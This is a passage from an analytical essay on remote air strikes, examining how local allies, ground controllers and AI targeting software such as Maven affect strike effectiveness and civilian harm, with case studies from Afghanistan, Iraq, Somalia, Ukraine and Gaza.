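In the published accounts of these three strikes, the first label came from people and intelligence reports, so any lesson for AI recommendations is an inference. But the same sequence could easily occur with AI. Software might flag a white Corolla because it visited a suspect compound. Staff who already think of it as the attackers' car would then see a heavy box as a bomb and an indirect route as evasion.

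Software could make the first label harder to correct. The analysts in Florida had formed their own view of the convoy from the video, but if Maven had already marked the vehicles as hostile, they might have started from the same label as everyone else. Fusion software, which can count one report as two, could also treat an analyst's interpretation as new evidence. If an analyst noted that a package was "assessed as explosives" only because the car was already suspect, that note could then raise the car's score.

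Software could keep a doubt on record that people would otherwise lose. It could attach the word "children" to the convoy's record and show it to everyone involved until somebody explained why it was wrong. At El Buur, it could have compared the analysts' passenger counts and withheld the strike request until the counts matched. A vision system might have detected a small figure in the courtyard in Kabul, although a partly hidden child is hard for software to detect too. These safeguards would work only if the screen showed contrary evidence as prominently as the original label.

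### What would settle the dispute

The Pentagon could resolve part of this dispute by releasing Lewis's counts without names or exact locations. Researchers would need the counts broken down by type of mission, whether ground troops were nearby, and whether a drone had supplied the video. They could then compare drones and crewed aircraft on similar missions and see how much of the tenfold gap remains.

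Those records would not show whether watching longer helps, because commanders may spend more time on the cases that are hardest to judge. An experiment could test this with recordings of past operations, some showing attackers and others only civilians. Researchers would tell some crews at the start that the vehicle was hostile and tell others nothing. They would also vary how long the crews watched and whether analysts' observations reached them by voice or by chat, then count how many crews noticed a child and told the commander.

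If watching for longer reduced mistakes only among crews who had not been given a label, hours of video would be a poor safeguard once someone had named a suspect. Giving another group the same label from software, with a confidence score, would show whether people abandon a machine's first guess more or less readily than a colleague's.

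## Whether ground controllers and local forces make remote strikes effective

People near the target can tell a distant crew things that its camera misses. They can also threaten enemy forces, who then have to move or shoot back and so reveal their positions. In the autumn of 2001, the United States combined air strikes, small special forces teams and Afghan militias to overthrow the Taliban in about two months. Military writers called this the Afghan model, and they still disagree about how good the local troops have to be for it to work. The question now applies to Ukraine, since Americans working in Germany have found targets for its forces to attack.

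### Why the enemy can't simply hide

Suppose 600 men hold a ridge six kilometres long. They hide from aircraft in groups of ten, one every 100 metres. When 200 local fighters attack a 300-metre stretch, they meet only about 30 defenders, although they are outnumbered three to one overall. The other defenders can help only by leaving cover and driving along the road. A ground controller on a nearby hill measures the position of their trucks, passes the coordinates to an aircraft and watches the bombs land. The local fighters then take and hold the ridge, because aircraft can't.

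*Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (Biddle, 2002) describes how a Taliban column drove up an exposed road on 18 November 2001 to recapture the village of Tarin Kowt. The Afghan defenders were frightened and ready to leave. American commandos on a ridge called in air strikes that destroyed much of the column, and the survivors fled.

An enemy that faces no threat on the ground can stay under cover. In *Airpower, Afghanistan, and the Future of Warfare*, Wills (2006) argues that NATO's aircraft struggled in Kosovo in 1999 because no friendly army accompanied them. NATO and US sources claimed that bombers eventually struck 800 to 1,200 Serbian soldiers after advancing Kosovan guerrillas drew them into the open, though the claim is controversial.

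The model also depends on crews who can accept a target at short notice. In Afghanistan, pilots received 80% of the targets they struck while already on their way, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *An Air War Like No Other*.

### The dispute over Afghanistan

Andres, Wills and Griffith (2005), in *Winning With Allies*, write that about 50 American special forces soldiers did what planners had expected to require 50,000 US ground troops. They think this approach can work in other countries, with allies much weaker than an American army. Biddle (2005), in *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare*, replies that it works only where the allies' skill and motivation are comparable to the enemy's.

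The case for weak allies rests mainly on Mazar-e-Sharif, a northern city that fell on 10 November. Wills puts the defenders at more than 5,000 and the attackers from the Northern Alliance, the main Afghan opposition, at about 2,000. Military planners normally want three attackers for every defender. Across the country, the Taliban had Soviet artillery and about 450 armoured vehicles, while the alliance relied on small arms and often travelled on horseback.

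Biddle's own evidence strengthens this case. He found that the Americans had no time to retrain their allies and delivered few weapons before the decisive northern battle. The Northern Alliance therefore had much the same men and equipment with which it had failed to win for years, yet it took the north within weeks of getting American air support. Biddle does not deny that air power made the difference, but he disputes that it would have been enough regardless of the ally.

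He bases this on interviews with 46 American participants. The Afghan Taliban were poorly trained and easy to find, and at Bishqab in October special forces spotted their positions from 8 to 10 kilometres away. The Taliban's al-Qaeda allies, many of them foreigners from Osama bin Laden's training camps, were better soldiers and learned quickly:

- At Bai Beche, on the way to Mazar-e-Sharif, they held old Soviet trenches. After more than two days of heavy bombing, enough men survived to stop the first assault. Cavalry under the warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum eventually overran them.
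- On Highway 4, south of Kandahar, they hid in culverts and burned-out vehicles. Nobody saw them until they opened fire and drove back the Afghan allies. A counterattack then came within 100 to 200 metres of American and Afghan positions before anyone noticed it.
- In Operation Anaconda in March 2002, the Americans concentrated every available sensor on an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. They found fewer than half of the positions that the fighting later revealed. On one hill, men in a command post with five bomb craters around it survived until American infantry overran them.

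In the ridge example, Biddle's objection is that even if bombs kill 20 of the 30 defenders, the remaining ten, armed with machine guns, can stop 200 men who run across open ground. Trained attackers would advance in short rushes while others fired to keep the defenders' heads down, which many militias can't do.

Wills answers that an ally needs to be good enough for the plan, and that American plans were often poor. At Tora Bora in December 2001, where the Americans hoped to trap bin Laden, one Afghan commander heard about the offensive at 7 a.m. and set off with 700 soldiers and no food. The Afghans saw the Taliban as their enemy, and the Taliban had already fallen. Some fighters allegedly took bribes to let al-Qaeda men through. In Operation Anaconda, the Americans told Afghan leaders the details only 72 hours in advance and had no formal plan in case the Afghans failed.

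Wills adds that if relative skill were decisive, American infantry in Anaconda should have achieved much more than the Afghans at Tora Bora, yet many of the enemy escaped in both battles. The comparison is weak because closing dozens of mountain trails is a different task from capturing a trench, and the Americans did capture positions. Wills is more persuasive about motivation, and he concedes that skill becomes critical when a plan requires complex manoeuvres under fire, which is most of what Biddle claims. They still disagree about how often a commander can avoid such a plan. A simple plan may be enough when the enemy has to move, but troops have to go in after an enemy who can stay hidden in good positions.

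The two sides also measure success differently. Andres and his colleagues judge it by the American troops saved and the political result, and they expected the model to ease the transition to stability and democracy. Biddle compares individual battles to explain why the Taliban lost military control without a large US ground force. Their employers also had a stake in the answer, because a war won mainly from the air strengthens the Air Force's claim to money. Wills was an Air Force pilot, and Biddle taught at the Army War College.

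Later events undermined the hope of stability. War on the Rocks recounted that in August 2021 the United States was using air strikes from outside Afghanistan to help the government hold its cities. The Taliban still took Kabul that month. Government troops had far better equipment than the Northern Alliance had in 2001, but many stopped fighting. This supports Biddle's argument about motivation, although American support was also much more limited than in 2001.

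### Northern Iraq in 2003

In 2002, Biddle warned that Iraq lacked a credible, trained opposition and that an Afghan-style campaign there looked unpromising without major US ground forces. He had also rated Kurdish fighters as less capable than the Iraqi army. The invasion of Iraq soon tested his prediction.

The Americans had planned to send an infantry division through Turkey into northern Iraq, but Turkey refused. Wills reports that 50 special forces teams instead joined the Kurdish peshmerga fighters. Their tasks included keeping 13 Iraqi divisions from moving south to defend Baghdad. On the morning of 3 April, one team and its Kurdish partners fought off a battalion-sized attack. The Iraqis attacked again in the afternoon and were moving around the side of the position when F-14 jets drove them back.

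At Debecka Pass, air power failed on the first day. Low cloud hid the Iraqi tanks, and an F-14 bombed the wrong position, killing 17 Kurds. The special forces stopped the tanks with their own anti-tank missiles. The next day, the Iraqis attacked again but retreated after the first few bombs.

The Kurds and Americans succeeded in the north, which counts against Biddle's forecast. Whether it counts against his theory depends on how good the Kurds were. A special forces captain, Joe Swiecki, told Wills that their skill was comparable to the Iraqis' and their motivation higher. If Swiecki was right, Biddle's conditions held and his mistake was to underrate the Kurds. But if analysts rate an ally as skilled only after it has won, no battle can disprove the theory.

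The main invasion force was also advancing on Baghdad from the south, so Iraqi troops in the north had other reasons to give up. L., Mulroy and Tovo (2021), in *Irregular Warfare*, emphasise another advantage, the partnership between the CIA and Army Special Forces.

### Libya and the war on Islamic State

In March 2011, Western aircraft stopped Muammar Gaddafi's tanks outside Benghazi, the rebels' main city. For months afterwards, poorly trained rebels advanced and retreated along the coast. Gaddafi's men began using similar pickup trucks, which made the two sides hard to tell apart from the air. Small teams from Britain, France and Qatar helped the rebels organize, and the rebels took Tripoli in August. Weak allies won without a foreign army, as Andres and his colleagues would expect. But they took five months and did better as they gained experience, which fits Biddle's argument. Measured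 by later stability, the campaign failed, since Libya was in civil war again by 2014.

The war on Islamic State from 2014 lasted much longer and tested several allies. In the Syrian town of Kobani, besieged and lightly armed Kurdish fighters reported enemy positions and, with heavy air support, retook the town in January 2015. Four months later, Iraqi government forces lost the city of Ramadi despite American air strikes. The Iraqi army recaptured Mosul in July 2017, after years of foreign training and nine months of street fighting in which its best units suffered heavy losses. These battles suggest that air strikes can save determined but poorly equipped troops, and that capturing a well-defended city takes trained troops.

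The peshmerga's motivation varied with the objective. In The Daily Signal's *‘The Sound of God’*, a peshmerga fighter said that independence would follow once the Kurds had destroyed Islamic State. Men who hope for a Kurdish state have more reason to risk their lives for Kurdish land than for an Arab city. The peshmerga were also not a single army. Their two main parties split in 1975, and the Middle East Institute's *The Army of Kurdistan* describes the creation of formal units as unfinished.

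### From a Kurdish position to an aircraft

In Afghanistan, the special forces often stood on a hill with the militia. For much of the war on Islamic State, the Americans kept most of their controllers away from the front, so a request had further to travel. Suppose a Kurdish platoon comes under fire from a machine gun in a farmhouse. In outline, the request would go through these steps:

1. The platoon commander reports the farmhouse and his own position to his headquarters by radio or phone.
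2. Kurdish or Iraqi officers pass the request to the coalition's strike cell in Erbil or Baghdad.
3. The strike cell points a drone at the farmhouse, works out precise coordinates and checks for friendly troops, civilians and protected places.
4. Iraqi or Kurdish officers confirm that none of their men are there, and the coalition's approving commander decides whether to strike.
5. A ground controller in the strike cell briefs the crew and clears them to attack, usually under the Type 2 rules described earlier.
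6. The platoon reports what happened and either advances or asks again.

Every handover takes time, and the machine-gunner may leave before the aircraft arrives. An officer in Erbil may also not know which of three farmhouses the platoon means. During the battle for Mosul, the coalition gave advisers nearer the front more authority to call in strikes. This sped up support for the troops but removed some central checking.

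The route also affects how much the ally's skill matters. A platoon that can read a map and describe a building clearly will get more useful strikes than an equally brave one that can't. The platoon also has to advance soon after the bomb lands, while the surviving defenders are still stunned.

### Ukraine reversed the roles

In Afghanistan and Iraq, people on the ground helped find the enemy for American aircraft to attack. The roles changed in Ukraine, where Ukrainians did the firing and Americans far from the front helped them find the enemy. The centre of this partnership was the US Army garrison in Wiesbaden, Germany, according to Deccan Herald's *Key takeaways from United States secret military partnership with Ukraine*, a summary of a 2025 New York Times investigation.

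American and Ukrainian officers met each morning to set priorities among Russian units, equipment and infrastructure. Intelligence officers from the United States and its partners then searched satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted communications for Russian positions. Task Force Dragon, an American operation, gave the Ukrainians the coordinates so they could shoot.

The officers called these positions "points of interest" because they worried that "targets" might provoke Russia. Gun crews still received coordinates to fire at, but the term did reflect a real division of authority. The Pentagon said in 2022 that Ukrainians combined American information with their own and made their own decisions. Jones (2026), in the US Army War College study *Out of the Shadows*, nevertheless concludes that American intelligence and the US military became part of the Ukrainian kill chain. The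 Biden administration limited what it shared so that Russia could not call the United States a party to the war. These limits shifted as the fighting changed, and Washington could not always control how Ukraine used the information.

Maven's part is harder to establish. The 18th Airborne Corps, which had developed its use of Maven in exercises, sent staff to Wiesbaden in 2022. Press reports in 2024 said the software helped Americans locate Russian equipment and that they passed these locations to Ukraine. There appears to be no public count of how many points of interest began as a Maven detection, how many an analyst rejected or how many proved wrong. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how much Maven contributed to the results, though it may have saved the analysts a great deal of time.

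This arrangement split human oversight between two armies. An American analyst could examine the image and decline to pass on a doubtful detection. The Ukrainian commander could refuse to fire, but if he received only coordinates, he would depend on the Americans for much of the evidence. American agencies had reason to hold back details because, as Jones notes, shared intelligence can expose the sources and methods behind it. A Ukrainian drone over the same spot could give the commander an independent view.

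Jones judges the effectiveness of intelligence sharing by whether it served American policy and gave Ukrainian forces more combat power. He considers it crucial from planning through combat, but his public sources do not allow him to separate its effect from that of weapons, training or Russian mistakes. The early headlines are even less useful as a measure. Meyer (2022), in *The U.S. really wants Russia to know it’s helping Ukraine with intelligence*, repeated a Ukrainian claim that a dozen Russian generals had died, many of them reportedly because of American intelligence, but the number of generals killed does not show whether an army is gaining ground.

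Ukraine recaptured large areas in the autumn of 2022, when Russian lines were thin in places. Its offensive the following summer, which also had American intelligence, stalled against minefields and trenches. The contrast is similar to that between Bishqab and Bai Beche, although Ukraine also lacked air superiority in 2023. Accurate coordinates help most against an enemy in the open. Against a dug-in enemy, attackers still have to clear the mines and take the trenches.

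### Separating the ally's skill from the air support

Researchers could settle much of the argument between Biddle and his critics with records from the war on Islamic State. Strike cells logged requests and had to turn some down because of cloud or because no aircraft was free, reasons that have little to do with how good the requesting unit was. Researchers could compare similar attacks with and without a strike and count how often the troops took their objective and still held it a week later. To avoid judging a unit's skill by the result, they would need ratings of its training that advisers wrote before the battle.

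Andres and his colleagues would be right if air strikes helped poor units as much as good ones, even against dug-in defenders, while Biddle would be right if poor units gained little in those attacks. Researchers should rate motivation separately, since Kobani and Tora Bora suggest it may matter more than formal training.

For Ukraine, the useful record is the list of points of interest, with the source of each one, whether Ukraine fired and what it hit. The United States suspended intelligence sharing for about a week in March 2025, which offers a rough comparison. If confirmed hits fell that week on distant targets but not on targets within view of Ukrainian drones, the difference would indicate how much the Americans had been contributing. This comparison alone would not be conclusive, because Ukrainian troops were already retreating in Russia's Kursk region and may have had fewer chances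 to fire.

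## Whether ground controllers and local forces prevent errors

A remote reviewer needs to know who is at a target, which of them are civilians and where friendly troops are. A soldier on a nearby roof can know things about this that a drone crew can't. He may recognise the family who live in a walled compound, notice children going in at dusk or remember that an allied platoon has moved in next door.

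But people near the target also cause mistakes, in four main ways:

- They send the wrong coordinates. A full grid reference has ten digits, and one wrong digit can move the bomb by a metre or by tens of kilometres, depending on which digit it is.
- They describe the target wrongly, or so loosely that another building fits.
- They have motives of their own, such as a feud with the people in the house.
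- They report an emergency. Commanders may then treat the strike as self-defence and skip checks that a planned attack would go through.

Most of the evidence comes from investigations of strikes that went wrong. When a controller refuses a strike, no one is killed and there is usually no public report, so these investigations can't show how often controllers prevent errors. They do show what can happen when the controller can't see the target.

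### Kunduz, October 2015

The Taliban captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000 in northern Afghanistan, on 28 September 2015. Two days later, US special forces and Afghan troops fought their way back in and set up a base in the police chief's compound, expecting to stay for 24 hours. They were still there on the night of 2 October, after almost four days of fighting with little rest. Major General William Hickman's team reconstructed what happened next in US Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016).

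An Afghan special unit planned to clear a compound belonging to the NDS, Afghanistan's intelligence service, and gave the Americans the compound's coordinates. It was about 500 metres from the American position, behind other buildings. The US ground controller spoke by radio from a vehicle to the crew of an AC-130 gunship. He did not tell them that he couldn't see the compound or that his description of it came from the Afghans.

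The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, without charts of protected sites. Its data link then failed, so the crew never received an email with the location of a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). To avoid a missile threat, the pilot flew a wider orbit, which made the sensors less accurate. When the sensor operator entered the coordinates supplied by Afghan forces, his camera pointed at an open field. About 300 metres away he saw a large walled complex, which was the hospital. The navigator asked whether this was the target but did not read out its coordinates, and 15 seconds later the controller said it was.

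The Afghan coordinates were correct. When the operator entered them again with the gunship directly overhead, the camera pointed at the NDS compound. He told the crew that he wanted to be sure they had the right place before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", but then told the controller that the coordinates had led to an open field and asked for a better description.

The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the NDS compound's only vehicle gate was on the south. One crew member later wrote that the description gave them "100% certainty", but the investigators noted that it fitted a typical Afghan urban area. The crew's certainty therefore rested almost entirely on the gate, which the description placed on the wrong side of the intended target. They had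 trusted a vague description over accurate coordinates. The accuracy of those coordinates is also evidence that the Afghans did not mean to direct the gunship at the hospital.

Urgency also contributed to the error. The crew reported nine people in the compound and saw no hostile act. Within a minute, the controller replied that the Taliban controlled the compound and that all nine were therefore hostile. He later asked the crew to "soften the target" for the Afghan unit, an expression with no set meaning in military procedure. The ground commander heard gunfire and concluded that the enemy had pinned down the Afghan convoy near the compound. The convoy, which one of the gunship's cameras had been following, was still about nine kilometres away, and nobody was firing at it. When the crew asked which rules allowed them to fire, the controller cited the defence of partner forces.

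The crew fired 211 rounds between 02:08 and 02:38. The investigators counted at least 30 dead, and Doctors Without Borders (2016) later counted 42, including 14 of its staff. The hospital had been on the no-strike list for almost a year, and at least 35 people in the chain of command had received its location by email. Doctors Without Borders staff, who knew what the aircraft was hitting, began calling US officers at 02:19. A headquarters asked the crew about their target but did not order them to stop.

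US Forces-Afghanistan found that both the ground commander and the aircraft commander had broken the rules of engagement and failed to distinguish civilians from fighters. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the investigators named 16 service members for possible discipline, and the US commander in Afghanistan concluded that the failures were not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The controller's presence had made matters worse because his reference to the building that "your sensor is on right now" led the crew to think he could see it too, and they mistook his second-hand account for an eyewitness's.

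### Galkayo, September 2016

Galmudug and Puntland are rival neighbouring regional states in Somalia. On 28 September 2016, a US strike in support of a Puntland unit killed Galmudug fighters near the divided town of Galkayo.

US Africa Command (AFRICOM) at first announced that it had killed nine members of al-Shabab. Its *U.S. self-defense strikes in Somalia* stated that the militants had attacked a Somali force pursuing bomb-makers, and it dismissed reports of other victims as incorrect. A Somali army general replied that the strike had killed only soldiers and civilians, and Africanews (2016) reported 22 dead and 16 injured. Galmudug counted 13 dead and accused Puntland of deliberately misleading the Americans, according to The East African's *Galmudug accuses Puntland of duping US into bombing its soldiers* (2016). Crowds in the south of the town burned the American flag (*US Strike on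 Galmudug Soldiers fuels clan tensions between Puntland and Galmudug*, 2020).

AFRICOM then changed its account. Arab News' *US airstrike in Somalia killed local militia, not Al-Shabab* (2016) describes a draft statement that acknowledged ten dead and three wounded. AFRICOM accepted in *U.S. Africa Command completes assessment on Galcayo strike* that the men were local militia. It found no civilian casualties and still judged the strike lawful because the militia had attacked the Puntland patrol.

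That finding leaves open whether Puntland lied. A Washington Post investigation, summarised by Airwars, suggests that the Americans may have made the first mistake. US surveillance imagery had shown a "suspicious group", and Puntland forces went to investigate. American advisers went with them, according to Military Periscope (2016). If this account is right, Puntland did not invent the target. Its officers may still have recognised their rivals and kept quiet, which would be very hard to prove from a radio or chat log.

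The gunfire that seemed to confirm these were al-Shabab fighters was poor evidence, because Galmudug's men also had reason to shoot at an armed patrol from Puntland. Long War Journal's *AFRICOM masks military operations in Somalia as self-defense strikes* (2016) objected to the "self-defense" label, which AFRICOM had used twice in three days. The objection has some force here, because a patrol that approaches a suspected enemy with drones overhead can create the emergency that then justifies the strike.

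### West Mosul, March 2017

In west Mosul, people on the ground reported a real target at the correct location, but more than 100 civilians still died. On the morning of 17 March 2017, Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service attacked part of the al-Jadidah district held by 35 to 40 Islamic State fighters. Iraqi observers saw two snipers firing from the second storey of a building.

Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who led the US investigation, describes in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017) how the request passed from the observers to two levels of Iraqi command, an Iraqi air controller, coalition advisers and then the strike cell in Erbil. The approving commander chose a bomb with 192 pounds of explosive and a delayed fuze, expecting the damage to stay on the second storey. The bomb struck at 08:24, in the sixth of 81 attacks that day in support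 of the same Iraqi force.

The building collapsed, killing 101 civilians inside and four next door. Another 36 people may have been there, but Isler found too little evidence to say what had happened to them. Task & Purpose reported that Iraqi civil defence counted 142 dead, one more than Isler's 105 deaths and 36 unresolved cases combined.

Isler attributes the collapse to Islamic State explosives, stored at the back of the building, that had more than four times the force of the bomb. He cites the position of the crater and traces of chemicals that this type of bomb does not contain. Collateral damage estimates exclude secondary explosions, so even a careful one would not have predicted the collapse.

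Nobody knew about the civilians. The Iraqis had held the same line for three days with the building in direct view and saw no civilians enter. Pulse Kenya's *US probe finds more than 100 civilians killed in Mosul air strike* reports that bad weather had kept drones from filming the area for two days. Fighters had also knocked holes between houses to move unseen.

An observer's failure to see civilians in such a place is weak evidence that none are there. Suppose there was an even chance that families were sheltering in the building, and an observer would have noticed them one time in three. Seeing nobody should lower the chance from 50% to only 40%. The strike cell needed to know both what the Iraqis had seen and how likely they were to have noticed any civilians who were there.

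Other people nearby did know. A well-known local man had invited the displaced families into his home, and Islamic State fighters warned his next-door neighbour to leave. In Kunduz, too, the best information came from people in the building. Soldiers a street away may know no more than a drone crew in Nevada about who is in the cellar.

### Three shorter cases

| Strike | Who named the target | What was lost | Deaths | Official finding |
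|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandahar, December 2001 | A US air controller with Hamid Karzai's fighters | The enemy's coordinates; a new battery had reset the GPS receiver to its own position | Three US soldiers and at least five Afghan allies | Defence officials blamed the battery change |
| Tabqa, Syria, April 2017 | The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), the mainly Kurdish US partner | The fact that SDF fighters held the position | 18 SDF fighters | The partner had wrongly identified the place as an Islamic State position |
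| Baghuz, Syria, March 2019 | SDF fighters under attack, through a US special operations commander | The presence of women and children, visible on another drone's sharper video | 56 in the 2022 review, including four civilians; about 80 in earlier estimates | No breach of the law of war, but failures in reporting and investigating the strike |

The explanation for Kandahar comes from a 2002 Washington Post report, the one for Tabqa comes from a Central Command statement, and the Baghuz finding comes from a review by General Michael Garrett. The New York Times had revealed the Baghuz strike in 2021. Its account of the sharper video came from people who had watched the footage in an operations centre in Qatar.

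In the first two strikes, the people who named the target bombed their own side, although they had every reason to be careful and no motive to lie. At Kandahar, a trained controller near the target still read out the wrong coordinates. Another person could have caught the error by checking whether the coordinates matched the team's own position. Software could make that check instantly if someone had recorded the position.

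### Looser approval and the self-defence label

During the war on Islamic State, commanders moved decisions closer to the front. USA Today reported in April 2016 that officers in Baghdad could approve some strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians, which had previously needed approval from Central Command's headquarters. In December 2016, the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, which gave advisers near the front in Mosul their extra authority. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which allowed commanders to approve strikes there without White House review.

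Coalition officers argued that Iraqi troops were dying while waiting for help, and denied having relaxed the rules of engagement. Their argument is reasonable when the adviser can see the street, but weaker when the adviser has only the partner's word for what is there, because a more distant officer might have asked how the partner knew. The Mosul strike still went through Erbil, and Isler's summary does not give the approving commander's rank, so outsiders can't tell whether the new rules affected the strike.

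Calling a strike self-defence could shorten the checks much further. In 2021, The New York Times described a secret American strike cell called Talon Anvil, which directed attacks on Islamic State between 2014 and 2019. About 20 people worked there at a time, in shifts around the clock. Former military and intelligence officials told the newspaper that the cell often avoided the usual checks by calling strikes self-defence, sometimes when the nearest fighting was far away. An officer cited in the newspaper's report on Baghuz estimated that by late 2018 the task force that ran the cell claimed self-defence for about 80% of its strikes.

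These accounts come from former insiders, and the Pentagon has not released the cell's records. There is a firmer figure for a different unit, at Kunduz. US Forces-Afghanistan counted 22 air strikes around the city in the days before the hospital attack, and the ground force had conducted 13 of them under self-defence rules. Many were surely justified, since the Taliban were attacking the base repeatedly. But a troop commander who gets used to requesting fire in self-defence during real emergencies may make the same request when the only sign of a threat is a distant sound.

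A partner's report of an attack is evidence that the people at the target are hostile, but it also reduces the time for checking whether they are. If the report is wrong, staff may skip the checks most likely to expose the error.

### Jamaame and the shared base at Bosaso

The latest cases from Somalia are harder to judge because the public doesn't know who named the targets. On 15 November 2025, explosions destroyed homes and a Koranic school in the southern town of Jamaame. The Guardian's investigation, published in Spanish by elDiarioAR as *Asesinados al volver del colegio*, found that at least 12 civilians were killed, eight of them children. The reporters relied on witnesses, photographs, videos and X-rays of wounded children. They think the drone operators very probably knew there were children in the area.

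AFRICOM confirmed that it had carried out strikes around the town on 14 and 15 November. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, which summarises an Al Jazeera report, AFRICOM concluded that the evidence did not show that the strikes had more likely than not caused the deaths. AFRICOM did not say whether its staff had interviewed survivors, relatives or hospital workers.

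A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency also recorded 12 civilian deaths, but its count covers 16 to 18 November and includes deaths from ground fighting as well as air strikes. The two counts may therefore describe different people, so the match does not confirm the Guardian's figure. The Guardian's witnesses, who say missiles hit particular houses on 15 November, are stronger evidence against AFRICOM's conclusion, but their accounts don't show why those houses became targets. A Somali unit in the ground battle might have reported the houses, or a drone crew might have chosen them from video alone.

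Oversight is even harder when two foreign air forces operate from the same place. Axadle Times, reposting another Guardian investigation, reports that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) launches drone strikes from an airfield at Bosaso, in Puntland, where AFRICOM and the CIA also have a command centre. On 10 November 2026, a strike in the mountains 35 kilometres away killed two men who, according to a relative, were gathering frankincense. AFRICOM denied carrying out a strike that day. Weapons experts said a fragment probably came from a Chinese-made guided bomb of a type the UAE has bought. The UAE did not answer the Guardian's questions.

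Puntland security officials said that the Americans and Emiratis exchange targets, and that 22 Puntland soldiers work in shifts between the two bases and help both prepare attacks. Nobody has shown that the Americans supplied the target on 10 November. The arrangement would still make a mistake hard to trace, because one country could supply the name, the other could drop the bomb, and the same local soldiers could have helped both.

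### Whether it helps to have the target in sight

No public dataset compares civilian harm in strikes where a trained controller could see the target with harm in strikes where nobody could. Sorting strikes by the official types of control would not provide this comparison, because Type 2 includes controllers both with and without a view of the target.

The nearest public evidence is indirect. In *"Troops in Contact"* (2008), Human Rights Watch found that planned air strikes in Afghanistan rarely killed civilians, and that most of the deaths came from unplanned strikes in support of ground troops. Those troops were close to the fighting and often had a controller with them, but this did not guarantee safety. The strikes were also hasty and often around villages, so the finding can't show whether controllers reduced or increased civilian deaths.

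The cases in this section suggest that a clear view helps prevent some errors but does little to prevent others. If the controller at Kunduz had been able to see the NDS compound, he would have known that its gate was on the other side. The controller at Kandahar had a clear view of the enemy, but his equipment gave him the wrong numbers. In Mosul, observers could see the building but not its lower floors. At Galkayo, the men on the ground may have seen the opposing force clearly and still not wanted to identify it.

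### When software agrees or disagrees with a local report

An AI system could provide a second opinion on a local ally's report, but its value depends on whether it uses different evidence. Suppose one in five of the houses that staff are considering shelters fighters. An ally reports 80% of the houses that do and, by mistake, 10% of the houses that don't. His report multiplies the odds that a house shelters fighters by 8, from 1:4 to 2:1, so there is a 67% chance that he is right about a house he reports.

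Suppose software flags 80% of the fighters' houses and 20% of the others. If the flag is based on separate evidence, such as fresh imagery, it raises the chance that the house is a fighter's from 67% to 89%. But if the flag came from the ally's own report, which an analyst had already entered into the database, the chance would still be 67%, even though the screen might look the same.

Agreement between a local ally and the software is more misleading when the ally has private motives. An ally with a grudge might report 40% of innocent houses as hostile, so his report would raise the chance of a correct strike to only 33%. If the software independently agreed, the chance would rise to 67%. Staff who didn't know about the grudge would think it was 89%, and would bomb innocent families three times as often as they expected.

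Disagreement can be more useful. If the honest ally reports a house and the software, using separate evidence, does not flag it, the chance falls from 67% to 33%. That should be enough to make staff look again, although it doesn't show which source is wrong. The ally may have seen men go into a cellar that no camera can reach, or the software may have matched the house to an entry on the no-strike list. An officer who always follows the same source would gain nothing from the other.

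At Kunduz, simple software without any AI might have caught the error by comparing the crew's aiming point with the coordinates the Afghans had given and with the no-strike list. The aiming point was about 400 metres from those coordinates and lay on a listed hospital. But the crew sent their aiming point to headquarters only a minute before firing, the data link was down, and nobody acknowledged the message. A warning system that relied on the same link would also have failed.

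The roles were reversed in an early use of Maven, during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha, Syria. Drawing on Manson's book, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the software detected a vehicle that people had missed and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor told NPR that the occupants were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

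The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but if the survivor is right, there was a mistake about who was in it. The raid team was only about 300 metres away. Being that close to the road did not help it identify the driver, but did give it a reason to fear an approaching vehicle. AI can add to the pressure on a ground team by reporting more possible threats than the team has time to examine.

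Staff could make both kinds of report more useful by recording how each source got its information. A ground report would state whether the person reporting saw the target, when, and who else supplied the information. A software flag would list the reports it was based on. The controller, like any other reviewer, should give his own account before he hears what the software found.

### Records that would show whether controllers help

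The Pentagon already holds much of the evidence. Strike logs and chat records from Iraq and Syria should show who requested each attack, whether anyone claimed self-defence and often what the controller could see. Researchers could compare attacks on similar buildings in the same district with and without a controller in sight of the target. Days when smoke or fog blocked the view would be especially useful, because the weather doesn't depend on how careful the unit was. Researchers would also have to allow for the weather's effect on drone cameras.

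If civilians died in 1% of strikes where a controller could see the target and 2% of the others, a study would need about 2,300 strikes in each group to detect the difference reliably. The coalition carried out more than 30,000 strikes against Islamic State, so there were probably enough.

Counting civilian deaths would be harder than sorting the logs. When the Red Cross reported that a strike had killed three civilians in west Mosul on 18 March 2017, the coalition's legal staff checked the strike log, the chat log and the post-strike assessment, according to a declassified review by the coalition's land command (CJFLCC-OIR, 2022). All three were military records. If military personnel couldn't see the target before a strike, they may also have missed the bodies afterwards, which would make blind strikes look safer than they were. Researchers would therefore have to visit a random sample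 of sites and interview residents, as the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal did in northern Iraq. In 2017 they reported civilian deaths in about one in five of the coalition strikes they examined, more than 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged.

The results could help distinguish between different causes of error. If harm fell sharply when a controller could see the target, armed forces would have good reason to require one for any strike that could wait. If it fell only when the controller had information from outside the local force, the independence of that information would matter more than the controller's distance from the target. If most of the excess harm came from strikes logged as self-defence, commanders could save more lives by demanding proof of the threat than by sending another controller.

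## Approval at high volume in Gaza

Israel's bombing of Gaza is the best-documented case of officers approving AI targeting recommendations in large numbers. It began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023). That is about 430 a day, the same average as in the first month of the US campaign in Iran. In the 2014 Gaza war, Israel struck at most 6,231 targets in 51 days.

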